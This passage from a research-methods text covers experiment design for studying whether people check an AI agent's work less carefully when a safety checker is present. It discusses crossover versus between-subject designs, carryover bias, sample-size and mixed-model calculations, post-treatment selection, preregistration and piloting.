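The log does not record why a participant refused a result. A participant who refuses the misaddressed email because they dislike its tone has not caught the error. Chen and colleagues handled this by recording whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation violated. Asking for a reason after every refusal would make refusing more work than releasing, so the program should show the refused results again after the tenth round and ask what was wrong with each.

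Suppose the error falls in round 6, and a participant has delegated the email. Timed from when the review screen appears, the participant opens the email at 2 seconds, leaves the window at 6, returns at 31, opens the instructions at 33 and releases the email at 38. They then rate the chance that it was correct at 85 percent. Elapsed review time is 38 seconds and active time is 13. Evidence sought is 100 percent, the error is missed, and the squared error of the confidence rating is 0.85² = 0.72. The participant opened every panel but didn't notice the wrong name, like the 11 students who opened every reading and followed the wrong diagnosis.

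## Between-subject and within-subject designs

In the running example, each participant works either with the checker or without it. This is a *between-subject design*, because the researcher compares different people. In a *within-subject design*, everyone would do one block of ten rounds with the checker and another without it, and the researcher would compare each person's two blocks. If half the participants take the blocks in one order and half in the other, the design is a *two-period crossover*.

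*Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) reviews between-subject and within-subject experiments in economics and psychology and finds that the two designs sometimes but not always give the same result. Economists mostly choose the between-subject design. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) cites a survey of two volumes of the journal *Experimental Economics* in which 41 of 58 studies used it.

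### What a within-subject design saves

Some people delegate more readily than others, whether or not there is a checker. These stable differences add noise to a between-subject design, which compares different groups of people, but a within-subject design removes them by comparing each person's behavior with and without the checker.

Suppose each person gets one score per condition, such as the number of irreversible tasks delegated. The scores have variance σ² in both conditions, and a person's two scores have correlation *r*. A between-subject study with *N* people, half in each group, estimates the checker's effect with a variance of 4σ²/*N*. A within-subject study with *M* people estimates it with a variance of 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*M*. The two studies are equally precise when

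*M* = *N*(1 − *r*)/2.

If people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a within-subject design with 50 people can match the statistical power of a between-subject design with 200. Even with no correlation, 100 people are enough because each person provides two scores.

The 50 people in the within-subject design each work twice as long, though, completing 20 rounds each and 1,000 in total, compared with 2,000 for 200 people doing ten. The share of working time saved always equals *r*, which can differ a lot between measures. A count over ten rounds may be fairly consistent from one block to the next, but each block has only one seeded error, and a single catch or miss is a poor guide to how careful someone usually is. If participants' individual chances of catching an error average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, *r* is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. The study then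 needs 84 people instead of 50 and saves only 16 percent of the working time.

Another advantage of within-subject designs, according to List, is that they can show how the effect varies between people. In a field experiment he published in 2004, men and women bargained with the same sports-card dealers, so he could estimate what share of the dealers discriminated. But the difference between a participant's two scores also reflects chance. Suppose the checker raises every participant's expected number of delegated irreversible tasks by two, the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and *r* is 0.5. About one participant in six would still, by chance, delegate fewer irreversible tasks with the checker than without it.

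### What participants carry from one block to the next

According to List, a within-subject design needs three assumptions that a between-subject design doesn't. Every participant has to stay until the last block (*balanced panel*), the time of measurement must not affect the outcome (*temporal stability*), and the treatment in one block must not carry over to behavior in another (*causal transience*). List considers the last assumption the hardest to satisfy.

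A 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy illustrates how judgments can depend on whether participants see one case or both. Participants judged a car salesman's lie that cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of those who judged only the $250 lie, 36 percent called it very unfair, compared with 18 percent of those who judged both lies. The smaller lie probably seemed milder next to the larger one.

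In a within-subject design, participants who see a checker appear or vanish can compare the two conditions and easily guess what the experiment is about. Someone who suspects that the researcher expects carelessness may act carelessly to be helpful or check harder to prove the researcher wrong. The researcher can't correct for this without knowing which reaction is more common.

The seeded errors cause another kind of carryover. Someone who catches a misaddressed email in the first block may distrust the agent throughout the second. Programmers similarly did better on silent errors right after a visible failure. Participants in the running example catch more errors without the checker, so more of those who start without it would begin their second block suspicious of the agent.

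Losing a safeguard may also affect people differently from gaining one. In *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, Streff (1986) had students drive a go-kart around a clay track in two phases of 15 trials. He randomly assigned them to gain a safety belt between the phases, lose it, wear it throughout or never wear it. He found no risk compensation when he compared belted with unbelted drivers, but students who gained the belt sped up more than those who lost it or didn't switch. Streff had also predicted that students who lost the belt would drive more cautiously, but his abstract reports risk compensation only for those who gained it.

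Streff suggests that a belt makes drivers feel safer only if they can compare driving with it to driving without it. His co-author on the go-kart research argues in *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, that only a comparison of the same people under different conditions can test risk compensation. This is reasonable if the theory concerns how people react to a *change* in protection. But a company also needs to know how people behave when its product has had a checker from the start, and a between-subject comparison can show this. Streff's own result also depended on comparing randomly assigned groups. Without the students who didn't switch, he could not have told whether those who gained the belt sped up because of it or because they had practiced.

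### Why counterbalancing doesn't remove unequal carryover

*Counterbalancing* means using both orders equally often. The table uses invented averages for each block to show how well it works in a crossover version of the running example. Participants delegate four irreversible tasks without the checker and six with it, so the true effect is +2.

| Carryover into block 2 | Order | Block 1 | Block 2 | With checker minus without | Average of both orders |
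|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Without, then with | 4 | 6 | +2 | |
| | With, then without | 6 | 4 | +2 | +2 |
| One extra task in both orders | Without, then with | 4 | 7 | +3 | |
| | With, then without | 6 | 5 | +1 | +2 |
| One extra task only after losing the checker | Without, then with | 4 | 6 | +2 | |
| | With, then without | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1.5 |

When everyone becomes bolder in the second block, the extra task inflates the difference in one order and reduces it by the same amount in the other, so the average is still right. In the last case, participants who lose the checker keep some of the bold habits they formed with it, and nothing in the other order offsets this. In general, the average of both orders is

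estimated effect = true effect + (*a* − *b*)/2,

where *a* is the carryover into the block with the checker and *b* the carryover into the block without it. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Drug trials can leave time between treatments for the drug to wear off, but participants don't forget a checker during a coffee break.

A researcher can test for unequal carryover by adding up each person's results from the two blocks and comparing the totals between the two orders. In the last case, the totals average 10 in one order and 11 in the other. The test is weak because it compares different people, so stable differences between them add noise. With 50 participants, a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the totals has a standard error of about 1, and the test would detect the unequal carryover only about one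 time in six. Yet the resulting bias of 0.5 is large enough to mislead, because the estimated effect has a standard error of just 0.28.

The usual remedy for carryover is to analyze only the first block. This turns the experiment into a between-subject study with 25 people in each group and doubles the standard error to 0.57. Restoring the planned precision would take 200 people, as many as the between-subject design needed. The remedy also works only if participants don't know during the first block that the safeguard will change.

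Researchers should choose between the two analyses before they see any data. If they switch to the first block alone when the test for carryover is significant, they will introduce another bias. A chance difference between the groups in the first block distorts the first-block estimate and makes the test more likely to be significant, so researchers would tend to rely on that estimate when it is least accurate.

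### How beliefs about an AI carry over

Researchers can also study carryover itself. Biswas and colleagues examined whether experience with an AI on one task changes what people expect from it on another. Their 240 participants, all US adults, checked sentences for grammar, planned a one-day trip and answered questions about images. They did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them, then saw the correct answer. The AI's scripted answers were correct in 30 percent of the grammar trials, 60 percent of the travel trials and 90 percent of the image trials. Participants earned £2.25 plus a performance bonus of up to £3.

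Before each task, participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that the AI would get the next answer right. They also predicted what their estimate would be after a correct answer and after a wrong one. After every trial, they gave a new estimate for the next one.

The two hypothetical estimates reveal how firmly someone holds a belief. Suppose a participant starts at 70 percent and expects to move to 73 after a correct answer or 63 after a wrong one. In the standard Bayesian model, this matches the belief of someone who has already seen nine answers. After *t* trials, the belief should have moved by

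(outcome − previous belief)/(9 + *t*)

in the latest trial, where the outcome is 100 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first trial should therefore move this person up by 3 points or down by 7.

Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the model predicted. The ratio of actual to predicted movement was 0.52 when Biswas and colleagues applied their strictest quality checks to the hypothetical estimates, which left 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials. Looser checks gave ratios of 0.47 to 0.49. People may well have underreacted to feedback, but measurement error could explain part of the gap. If the hypothetical estimates are a noisy measure of how firmly people hold their beliefs, the ratio can fall below 1 even when people update correctly.

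Beliefs also predicted delegation. A belief 10 points higher was associated with about 20 percent higher odds of letting the AI answer, equivalent to a delegation rate of about 55 percent instead of 50. With beliefs held constant, 10 points more confidence in one's own ability was associated with about 14 percent lower odds. Beliefs predicted delegation most strongly for grammar and least strongly for the image questions, where people already delegated often. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so something else about optimistic participants may have made them delegate more.

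In the main analysis, participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as carryover from one task to the next, but part of it probably reflects stable optimism. Participants' initial belief was 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, and a trusting person will expect more from the AI in every task, whatever happened before. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the difference fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. That analysis has only two observations per person and probably underestimates carryover, because a high belief at the start of the second task also raises the belief at its end.

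The starting belief for the next task was 0.9 points higher for each 10-point increase in the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, so coming from the image questions instead of the grammar task raised it by about 5 points. The task order was random, so stable optimism can't explain this difference. But the difference could come from the previous task itself as well as the AI's accuracy, because the AI's accuracy on a given task never varied.

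If beliefs affect delegation as strongly as the correlation suggests, a five-point effect would change a delegation rate of 50 percent by only about 2 percentage points. Carryover in a crossover experiment on safeguards could be much larger, since both blocks would use the same agent for the same kinds of tasks.

Biswas and colleagues wanted to measure carryover, the effect of experience with one task on the next, so they needed a within-subject design, in which each person does more than one task. In a comparison of safeguards, carryover would bias the results.

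### Three forms of assistance in one experiment

Carryover may have biased the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026). The 243 participants traded colored chips in groups of three, and each chip color had a different private value for each player. Every group played three games in random order, with a different form of AI assistance in each. The Advisor recommended a move, the Coach commented on the player's planned move, and the Delegate made the move itself. On every turn, players decided whether to use the assistance.

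Groups achieved 62 percent of the maximum possible gains when they had access to the Delegate, 56 percent with the Coach and 54 percent with the Advisor. Groups without AI in an earlier study had achieved 54 percent. The Delegate's advantage over these earlier groups was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). When participants were asked which form they would use again, 44 percent chose the Advisor, 19 percent the Delegate, 15 percent the Coach and 21 percent none.

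The within-subject design suits the question about preferences because people can compare the three forms properly only after trying all of them. It suits the comparison of gains less well because a player who learns from the Coach may bargain better in the next game, which would inflate the gains measured for the Advisor or the Delegate. Each of the six possible orders had 13 to 15 groups, but this balance can't remove carryover that differs between forms, and the main statistical model includes no term for order. Analyzing only the first games would avoid the problem but leave 26 to 30 groups for each form of assistance.

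The design also does little to strengthen the comparison with groups that had no AI, which came from an earlier study. Zhu and colleagues used the same recruitment criteria, pay and game mechanics as that study, but they did not randomly assign people to play with or without AI. Randomizing the order of the games would not correct for any difference in bargaining skill between the two sets of players. Including a game without AI in the same session would have made this a within-subject comparison too, but it would also have lengthened the session and created more opportunities for carryover.

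Attrition was another drawback. Zhu and colleagues lost a quarter of their 324 recruits because they excluded every group in which anyone failed to finish all three games. A delegation experiment with one person per session would lose fewer people this way, but a session twice as long still gives each participant more time to quit.

### The mixed design of the running example

The running example uses a mixed design. The safeguard, a checker, varies between participants, while irreversibility and exposure to the seeded error vary within participants. Each participant therefore has the checker in every block or in none, so its effect can't carry over into a block without it.

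Irreversibility can safely vary within participants because ordinary office work includes both emailing customers and filing invoices. List calls a within-subject design *stealth* when participants don't notice the treatments. His card dealers bargained with so many customers that one more man or woman didn't stand out. Participants in the running example can see both the email and the filing task, but the pairing doesn't reveal that the experiment is about safeguards. The design also lets every participant choose between the two tasks, which would be impossible if one group had only emails and another only files.

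Exposure to the seeded error varies within participants because everyone works both before and after it. The error falls in rounds 4 to 9, and half of the participants have encountered theirs by the start of round 7. Comparing the two halves' choices in that round shows how an error affects later delegation, both with and without the checker. The comparison includes all participants, whether or not they caught the error. The effects of errors carry over into later rounds, but the balanced schedule keeps their timing from favoring either group.

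In this design, stable differences between people remain in the comparison of the two groups, so this comparison needs the full between-subject sample. The researcher could use fewer people by having everyone start with a block without the checker, then giving the checker to a random half and adjusting for each person's first score. This takes about *N*(1 − *r*²) people, or 150 instead of 200 when *r* is 0.5. But it would measure how people respond to gaining a checker, as with the students who gained a belt, and the extra block would make every session longer. The running example omits this block because it concerns people who have had the checker from the start.

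Streff's results suggest that a between-subject comparison might miss risk compensation because participants have nothing to compare the checker with. This problem may be smaller here, since participants read that the checker stops about half of the agent's mistakes, while the go-kart drivers had to judge the belt by how it felt. Still, if the two groups behave alike, the researcher can't conclude that users would stay careful after an update adds a checker to a product they already know.

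### When a full within-subject design is better

To study how people respond to such an update, researchers need participants to experience the change. The best design then has four groups, as in the go-kart experiment: one gains the checker, one loses it, one always has it and one never does. Researchers can compare each group that switches with the group that started under the same conditions and didn't switch, and can report the effects of gaining and losing the checker separately.

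A full within-subject design also works well when the safeguards differ in ways participants hardly notice, such as the order of details on an approval screen. The program can mix the versions at random over dozens of short decisions, so that neither version always follows the other. As in the running example, participants should get feedback only at the end.

Sometimes a crossover is the only practical choice. If only 20 hospital pharmacists are available, a between-subject comparison of ten with ten will miss all but very large effects. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve technology employees each test both of two review displays for a similar reason, since differences between people would have made a between-subject comparison that small too imprecise. With so few participants, a somewhat biased crossover can still be more accurate on average than an unbiased but very noisy comparison.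 In the earlier example, the crossover with 50 people had a bias of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.28, which gives a typical error of √(0.5² + 0.28²) = 0.57, about the same as for the first block alone. With 20 people, the typical error would be 0.67 for the crossover and 0.89 for the first block. This advantage depends on the carryover being no larger than in the example, so the researcher should report the averages for each block and order to show readers how much the two orders differ.

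## Sample size and analysis

The running example compares people who have the checker with people who don't, so it needs enough participants for the differences between people to average out. The number needed depends mostly on which outcome the researcher wants to measure. The calculations below are for 80 percent *power*, meaning that if the checker has the assumed effect, four out of five such experiments would detect it. They use a two-sided 5 percent test, which gives a positive result one time in twenty when there is no effect.

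To compare two percentages, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent observations, where p₁ and p₂ are the percentages expected in the two arms. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The square of their sum is 7.85.

### Choices are cheap to measure and harm is expensive

| Outcome | Expected change | Calculation | Observations per arm | People per arm |
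|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates the irreversible task | 40% to 60% | 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04 | 94 if independent | 35 |
| Catches the seeded error | 50% to 30% | 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04 | 91 | 91 |
| Suffers a loss | 10% to 21% | 7.85 × 0.2559 / 0.0121 | 166 | 166 |

Since each participant makes ten choices, ten people per arm might seem enough to supply 94 of them. But someone who delegates the email in round 1 will probably do so again in round 2, so the second choice adds less information than a choice by somebody new. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction for students taught in the same group. The researcher multiplies the sample size by the *design effect*,

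DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where *m* is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. In a delegation experiment, the "group" is one person's ten choices. If their correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The experiment then needs 94 × 3.7 = 348 choices per arm, or 35 people making ten each.

Medical researchers use the same method when they measure a patient repeatedly. *Lifestyle counseling during pregnancy and offspring weight development* gives an example with 13 measurements per child and a correlation of 0.57 between measurements of the same child. The design effect is 7.84, so each group needs 3,466 measurements, or 267 children. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, multiplying the sample size by the design effect also works for counts and ordered categories, so it suits a free-choice menu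 or the five-point irreversibility scale.

The correlation is the weakest assumption in the calculation. A correlation of 0.1 would require only 18 people per arm, but 0.5 would require 52. The true value may be closer to 0.5, since differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in how often Dizon and colleagues' participants used their assistant. However, the crossover illustration, with its standard deviation of two tasks, implied a correlation of only 0.07. Longer sessions do little to reduce the number of people needed. At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the session to 20 rounds reduces the requirement only from 35 people to 32, and no number of rounds brings it below 29.

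Each participant gets one seeded error, so the analysis of error catching needs no design effect, but each person supplies only one observation. A difference in harm is even harder to detect because it is expected to be 11 percentage points instead of 20. With 35 people per arm, an experiment has 80 percent power for choices, about 41 percent for catching errors and about 25 percent for harm.

The harm figures compare people who have a working checker without knowing it (0.10) with people who know they have one (0.21). Detecting the difference between people with no checker (0.20) and people with a known checker (0.21) would take about 25,600 people per arm. If risk compensation almost exactly cancels a safeguard's benefit, an experiment that measures only harm can't distinguish that safeguard from one that never worked.

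A better measure is the number of wrong emails that participants release, counted before the checker decides which to stop. The expected rates are then 0.20 without the checker and 0.42 with it, and 66 people per arm are enough. The checker's decision is a coin toss that participants never see, so including it only adds noise to the measure of their behavior.

### The mixed-effects model

Analyzing all 350 choices per arm as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. If the checker had no effect on choices, a test at the 5 percent level would then give a significant result about 31 percent of the time. Hossain and colleagues give this as their reason for not treating their 960 approval decisions as independent.

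They and Yan used *mixed-effects models*, which estimate the treatment's effect along with how much people and tasks vary. For the choices in the running example, the model is

logit P(yᵢⱼ = 1) = β₀ + β₁Tᵢ + uᵢ + wⱼ + sⱼTᵢ.

Here, yᵢⱼ is 1 if participant *i* delegates the irreversible task in pair *j*, and Tᵢ is 1 if that participant has the checker. Using the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The term β₀ is the starting level without the checker, and β₁ is the checker's average effect. The other three terms are random, so the model estimates how widely they vary across participants or pairs. The term uᵢ is a participant's general readiness to delegate emails, wⱼ is the general appeal of the email in a pair, and sⱼ allows the checker to have a larger effect on some pairs than on others.

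The task terms matter because the researcher wants to draw conclusions about irreversible tasks in general. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, explain that treating both participants and materials as random lets results generalize beyond the materials tested. Suppose the checker's effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten pairs, this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 10/√10 = 3.2 points, however many people take part. With a pool of 30 pairs, it falls to 1.8 points.

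Statisticians disagree about how many terms like sⱼ to include. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of accented speech, describes one school that adds as many as possible and another that adds only those that significantly improve the model. Adding terms tends to reduce false positives but can increase false negatives. A small set of tasks may also provide too little data to estimate them. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals* had 24 words per translation direction, and the fullest models gave unstable estimates, so the researchers kept only the simpler terms for people and words. A delegation experiment with ten pairs would probably have the same problem. The researcher should decide beforehand which term to drop first if the model fails.

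The model for caught errors has to omit uᵢ because one observation per person can't separate that person's usual care from chance.

Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, note that most power formulas don't cover experiments that sample both people and materials. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend estimating power by simulation. The researcher writes a program that generates data with the assumed effect and the assumed variation between people and tasks, fits the model, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The share of repetitions with a significant result is the estimated power.

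*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used a simulated power analysis, based on the effect in pilot data, to choose its sample size. The analysis suggested 120 participants after exclusions. The researchers recruited 140 and kept 123.

Basing the sample size on the effect found in a pilot is risky. If the true rise in risky choices in the running example were 20 points, a pilot with 20 people per arm would estimate it with a standard error of about 9 points. The pilot could easily give an estimate of 30 points, which would lead to a sample of 15 people per arm, or 10 points, which would lead to 143. It is safer to use the pilot to estimate the correlation and the starting percentages, and to base the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter.

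### When the safeguard changes which cases there are to compare

The checker may make people review emails less carefully, but it also changes who delegates emails. Measuring the first effect by comparing average review times for delegated emails therefore suffers from post-treatment selection, as does Yan's comparison of approvals among prompts that participants' own rules had selected.

In this invented example, half of the participants are careful and half are quick. The checker makes everyone review 20 percent faster.

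| | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| Emails delegated by each careful participant | 0 | 4 |
| Time a careful participant takes to review an email | 40 s | 32 s |
| Emails delegated by each quick participant | 8 | 8 |
| Time a quick participant takes to review an email | 10 s | 8 s |
| Average emails delegated | 4 | 6 |
| **Average review time per delegated email** | **10 s** | **16 s** |
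| Average if everyone reviewed an email | 25 s | 20 s |

The naive comparison shows review time rising by 60 percent with the checker, even though every participant has become less careful. Careful people don't delegate any emails without the checker, so their 40-second reviews are missing from that group's data, while a third of the reviews in the group with the checker are by careful people. A mixed-effects model can't solve this problem, because it has no reviews by careful people without the checker to use for comparison.

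*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that comparing treated and untreated people who have the same value of a variable measured after treatment generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged. Here, that variable is whether someone delegated the email.

The sign of an estimated effect can reverse in real data too. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) told some respondents that Donald Trump had endorsed a Colorado judge. The endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among respondents who considered their own politics close to hers, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than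 those who felt close to her without it. Montgomery and colleagues also found that 35 of 75 experimental papers in leading political science journals had selected on or adjusted for something that the treatment could have changed.

The researcher compares everyone assigned to one arm with everyone assigned to the other, using an outcome that all participants have. Catching the seeded error is one such outcome, because everyone meets a seeded error whichever task they delegate. Total review time over ten rounds is another, but it measures something different. If reviewing a file takes half as long as reviewing an email, the checker raises the average total in the example from 145 to 148 seconds. This correctly estimates the checker's effect on total review time, but it combines faster reviews with a shift toward tasks that take longer to review.

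Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, shows how to redefine an outcome so that every participant has a value. In his example, election officials received the same question from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. The original researchers had compared the friendliness of the replies, but officials answered Latino names less often, so the two sets of replies came from different kinds of officials. Among the replies, those to Latino names were friendly 3.5 percentage points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Coppock counted a missing reply as "not friendly", the gap was 6 points and significant. In a delegation experiment, the researcher can similarly count the emails each participant releases without opening them, with zero for anyone who delegates none. This count doesn't distinguish a greater willingness to delegate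 from less careful checking, but both contribute to harm.

Coppock also calculated the lowest and highest possible effects on friendliness among officials who would have replied to either name. These were −66 and +65 points, so this method is of little help when selection is strong.

The researcher can impose a few tasks on all participants. In the running example, this adds rounds 11 and 12, in which everyone must delegate the same two emails, and the researcher compares their review times. The invented averages would be 25 and 20 seconds, which correctly shows a 20 percent drop. These rounds come last because making people delegate emails earlier might change their later choices. The agent's results are correct in both rounds, so each participant still sees only one error. The questions planned for after round 10 move to the end of round 12.

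Imposed rounds can't show how people review the tasks they chose to delegate. Someone who would never have trusted the agent with an email may read it with unusual care when the delegation is imposed. Averages from these rounds include such people, so the averages describe the checker's effect on all participants rather than on typical users of the agent.

**Reweighting to a common task mix.** Selection can also change the mix of tasks that participants delegate. Suppose short emails take 10 seconds to review and long ones take 30, and the checker reduces these times to 8 and 24 seconds. Without the checker, participants delegate three short emails for every long one, so the average review time is 15 seconds. With it, they delegate equal numbers, and the average rises to 16 seconds even though each type of email takes less time to review. If the researcher gives short and long emails equal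 weight in both arms, the averages become 20 seconds without the checker and 16 with it, which correctly shows a decrease.

Reweighting requires no change to the session, but it corrects only for differences the researcher has recorded. Yan recalculated approval rates as if every group had seen the same seven overreach actions in the same two orders, and the rates barely changed, with the rate under standing rules going from 66.8 to 66.7 percent. As Yan acknowledges, this can't correct for how participants' own rules selected the prompts. Reweighting has the same limit with careful and quick participants. A practice review before random assignment would show who is careful, but without the checker there would still be no email reviews by careful people to reweight. Imposed rounds are therefore the best remedy for review time.

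The same bias can arise when researchers exclude participants. Montgomery and colleagues warn against dropping people who fail a manipulation check or an attention check after the treatment has begun. Attention checks should come before random assignment. If participants quit, the researcher can calculate the result under the most extreme assumptions about what they would have done. Suppose five of 100 people in each arm leave before reaching the error, and 48 of the remaining 95 catch it without the checker, compared with 29 of 95 with it. Under those assumptions, the checker lowered the catch rate by between 14 and 24 percentage points. That range reflects only the missing data, not sampling error.

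### Claiming that nobody compensated

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that risk compensation is absent. With 35 people per arm, the 95 percent interval for the change in task choice extends about 14 points either way. An observed rise of 5 points would be nonsignificant but compatible with a true rise of 19, almost the whole effect the experiment was designed to detect.

To claim that the checker causes no important risk compensation, the researcher needs a *margin*, the largest change that still counts as unimportant. The claim holds if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. The researcher has to fix the margin before collecting data, because afterward it is easy to choose one that the result meets.

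The harm formula offers a way to choose it. The checker is supposed to reduce harm from 0.20 to 0.10. If the researcher will tolerate losing a quarter of this gain, harm can rise to 0.125. With checking unchanged, participants would reach that level by delegating five irreversible tasks instead of four. The margin for task choice is therefore 10 percentage points. If the true change is zero, the experiment needs

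7.85 × 0.48 / 0.10² = 377 independent choices per arm,

and the design effect raises this to 140 people. That is four times as many as it takes to detect a 20-point rise, because the margin is half as large.

The same tolerance for checking allows the catch rate to fall from 50 to 37.5 percent, and ruling out a larger fall takes about 251 people per arm. Even if both tests succeed, both behaviors could still change by as much as their margins allow. Harm would then be 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 times the expected level, and more than half of the gain would be lost. A single margin on wrong emails released would cover both behaviors, but ruling out a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 would take about 1,000 people per arm.

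Published experiments on agent approval have not been able to claim that different designs preserve legitimate approvals about equally well. Yan's participants let most of the necessary actions through under all three permission designs, but Yan had not preregistered an equivalence margin, so did not claim the designs were equivalent. Hossain and colleagues write that they can't claim their consequence display preserved legitimate approvals within five points of the log. Their interval for the difference reached almost 11 points below zero. Judging from its width, they would have needed roughly 140 participants per screen instead of 20 to support that claim, even if the true difference was zero.

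### What to fix in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated analysis plan before collecting the data. For the running example, the plan should state the main outcomes, the number of participants, the margin, the model and its fallback, and the rules for excluding people and handling failures of the simulated agent. It should also state when recruitment stops, because a researcher who tests the data at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 14 percent chance of a false positive instead of 5 percent.

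The plan also has to correct for testing several outcomes, since three independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 14 percent chance of at least one false positive. The Holm correction orders the results from the smallest p-value to the largest. With three outcomes, the smallest has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. With p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, only the first outcome is significant, because 0.030 is above 0.025.

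Whether a result is significant can depend on which tests the researcher corrects together. Yan had preregistered a correction for two hypotheses, neither of which the data supported. A later, stricter check corrected six tests together. The difference in blocked overreach between standing rules and automatic review was significant on its own but not after this correction (adjusted p = 0.068). Because Yan chose the six tests after the results were in, it matters little whether the adjusted p-value falls just above or just below 0.05.

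The running example has two main outcomes, task choice and caught errors. Planning for the stricter threshold of 0.025 raises the sample needed for caught errors from 91 to 110 people per arm, but the margin for task choice requires 140. The experiment therefore recruits 156 people per arm, or 312 in total. This leaves 140 per arm even if one in ten quit, and lets the error schedule, which repeats after every 12 participants, run exactly 13 times in each arm. These figures don't account for variation between task pairs. If the checker's effect varies by 10 points across 30 pairs, the power to meet the margin with 140 people per arm falls from 80 to about 70 percent, so the researcher should run the simulation before choosing a sample size.

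### Piloting with people and with simulated participants

A pilot with a few dozen complete sessions provides the numbers that researchers had to assume in the sample size calculations, mainly the catch rate without a checker and the correlation among one person's choices. It also shows whether people understand the instructions. A new tool helps researchers test the instructions by having language models play the participants.

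*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for improving drafts of surveys and experiments. The tool creates 50 fictional people who match the intended population, and a language model answers every question as each of them. A second model reads the reasoning behind the answers. If the reasoning shows different interpretations of a question, the tool reports a possible flaw. It doesn't use the answers to predict what real people would say.

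Hazra and colleagues tested the tool on a 112-question survey experiment about AI-generated misinformation. They compared the tool with a human pilot and with a language model that reviewed the survey without simulating anyone. In the human pilot, six online participants each received $25 to complete the survey and criticize its questions. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (essential).

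| Source of criticism | Flaws reported | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated participants | 82 | 2.44 |
| Language model without simulation | 34 | 2.31 |
| Six human participants | 103 | 1.53 |

Criticisms from the simulation and the plain language model were both rated significantly higher than those from people, but not significantly differently from each other. The simulation's main advantage was that it found more flaws. It reported 49 serious flaws that the plain model missed, while the plain model reported 11 that the simulation missed. On the 14 questions that all three sources criticized, the simulation's criticisms were also rated significantly higher than those from either of the other sources.

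The comparison has several weaknesses. It covers a single survey, which one of the researchers had written, and the raters were building the tool. The plain review used Claude Opus 4.6, while the tool's critic used the newer Opus 4.8, so part of the critic's advantage may come from a better model. The human pilot was also a weak baseline, because online participants are rarely trained to criticize surveys. Interviewing them about how they understood each question might have revealed more.

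Twelve experienced researchers then tried the tool on their own studies. When they disagreed with its severity rating for a flaw, they lowered the rating four times as often as they raised it. One researcher who worked with Indian participants said the simulated people resembled "a very 1980s archetype" but still found the tool's criticisms accurate. Hazra and colleagues intend the tool to supplement human pilots, not replace them.

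For a delegation experiment, the tool could test the message about the checker. Some simulated participants might take "stops about half of the agent's mistakes" to mean that half of all emails contain mistakes, and the researcher could reword the sentence before paying anyone. But a simulated participant that answers written questions doesn't get tired, overlook a wrong name or decide whether to believe the researcher, so the researcher needs people to measure the correlation between choices, the review times and the catch rate. The comparison with the human pilot doesn't show how well the tool would work for a delegation pilot, because it scored what the six people wrote about the survey, and a delegation pilot is useful mainly for the log of what participants do.

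## Payment, deception and realism

People can take risks with an agent only if they can lose something when it makes a mistake. The volunteers who judged Hossain and colleagues' approval screens had nothing to lose, and Venerina and colleagues paid their participants only for their time. With flat pay and an imaginary mailbox, the running example could hide or exaggerate risk compensation.

Participants who never cared about errors won't show much compensation (checking less because there is a checker). If only 5 percent of people without the checker catch the error, adding the checker can't lower that rate much. Other participants may check everything because they think the researcher wants them to. Being told about the checker gives them an excuse to stop, and stopping doesn't reduce their pay. Some of them would probably have kept checking if money had been at stake, so flat pay makes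 the checker's effect look larger than it is.

Another problem with the running example is that its two tasks match in length and pay, but only one can do lasting damage. Participants who care about the damage should never delegate the irreversible task, and those who don't care have no reason to prefer either one. The payments therefore have to give participants a reason to delegate the irreversible task as well as a reason not to.

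### A payoff table for the running example

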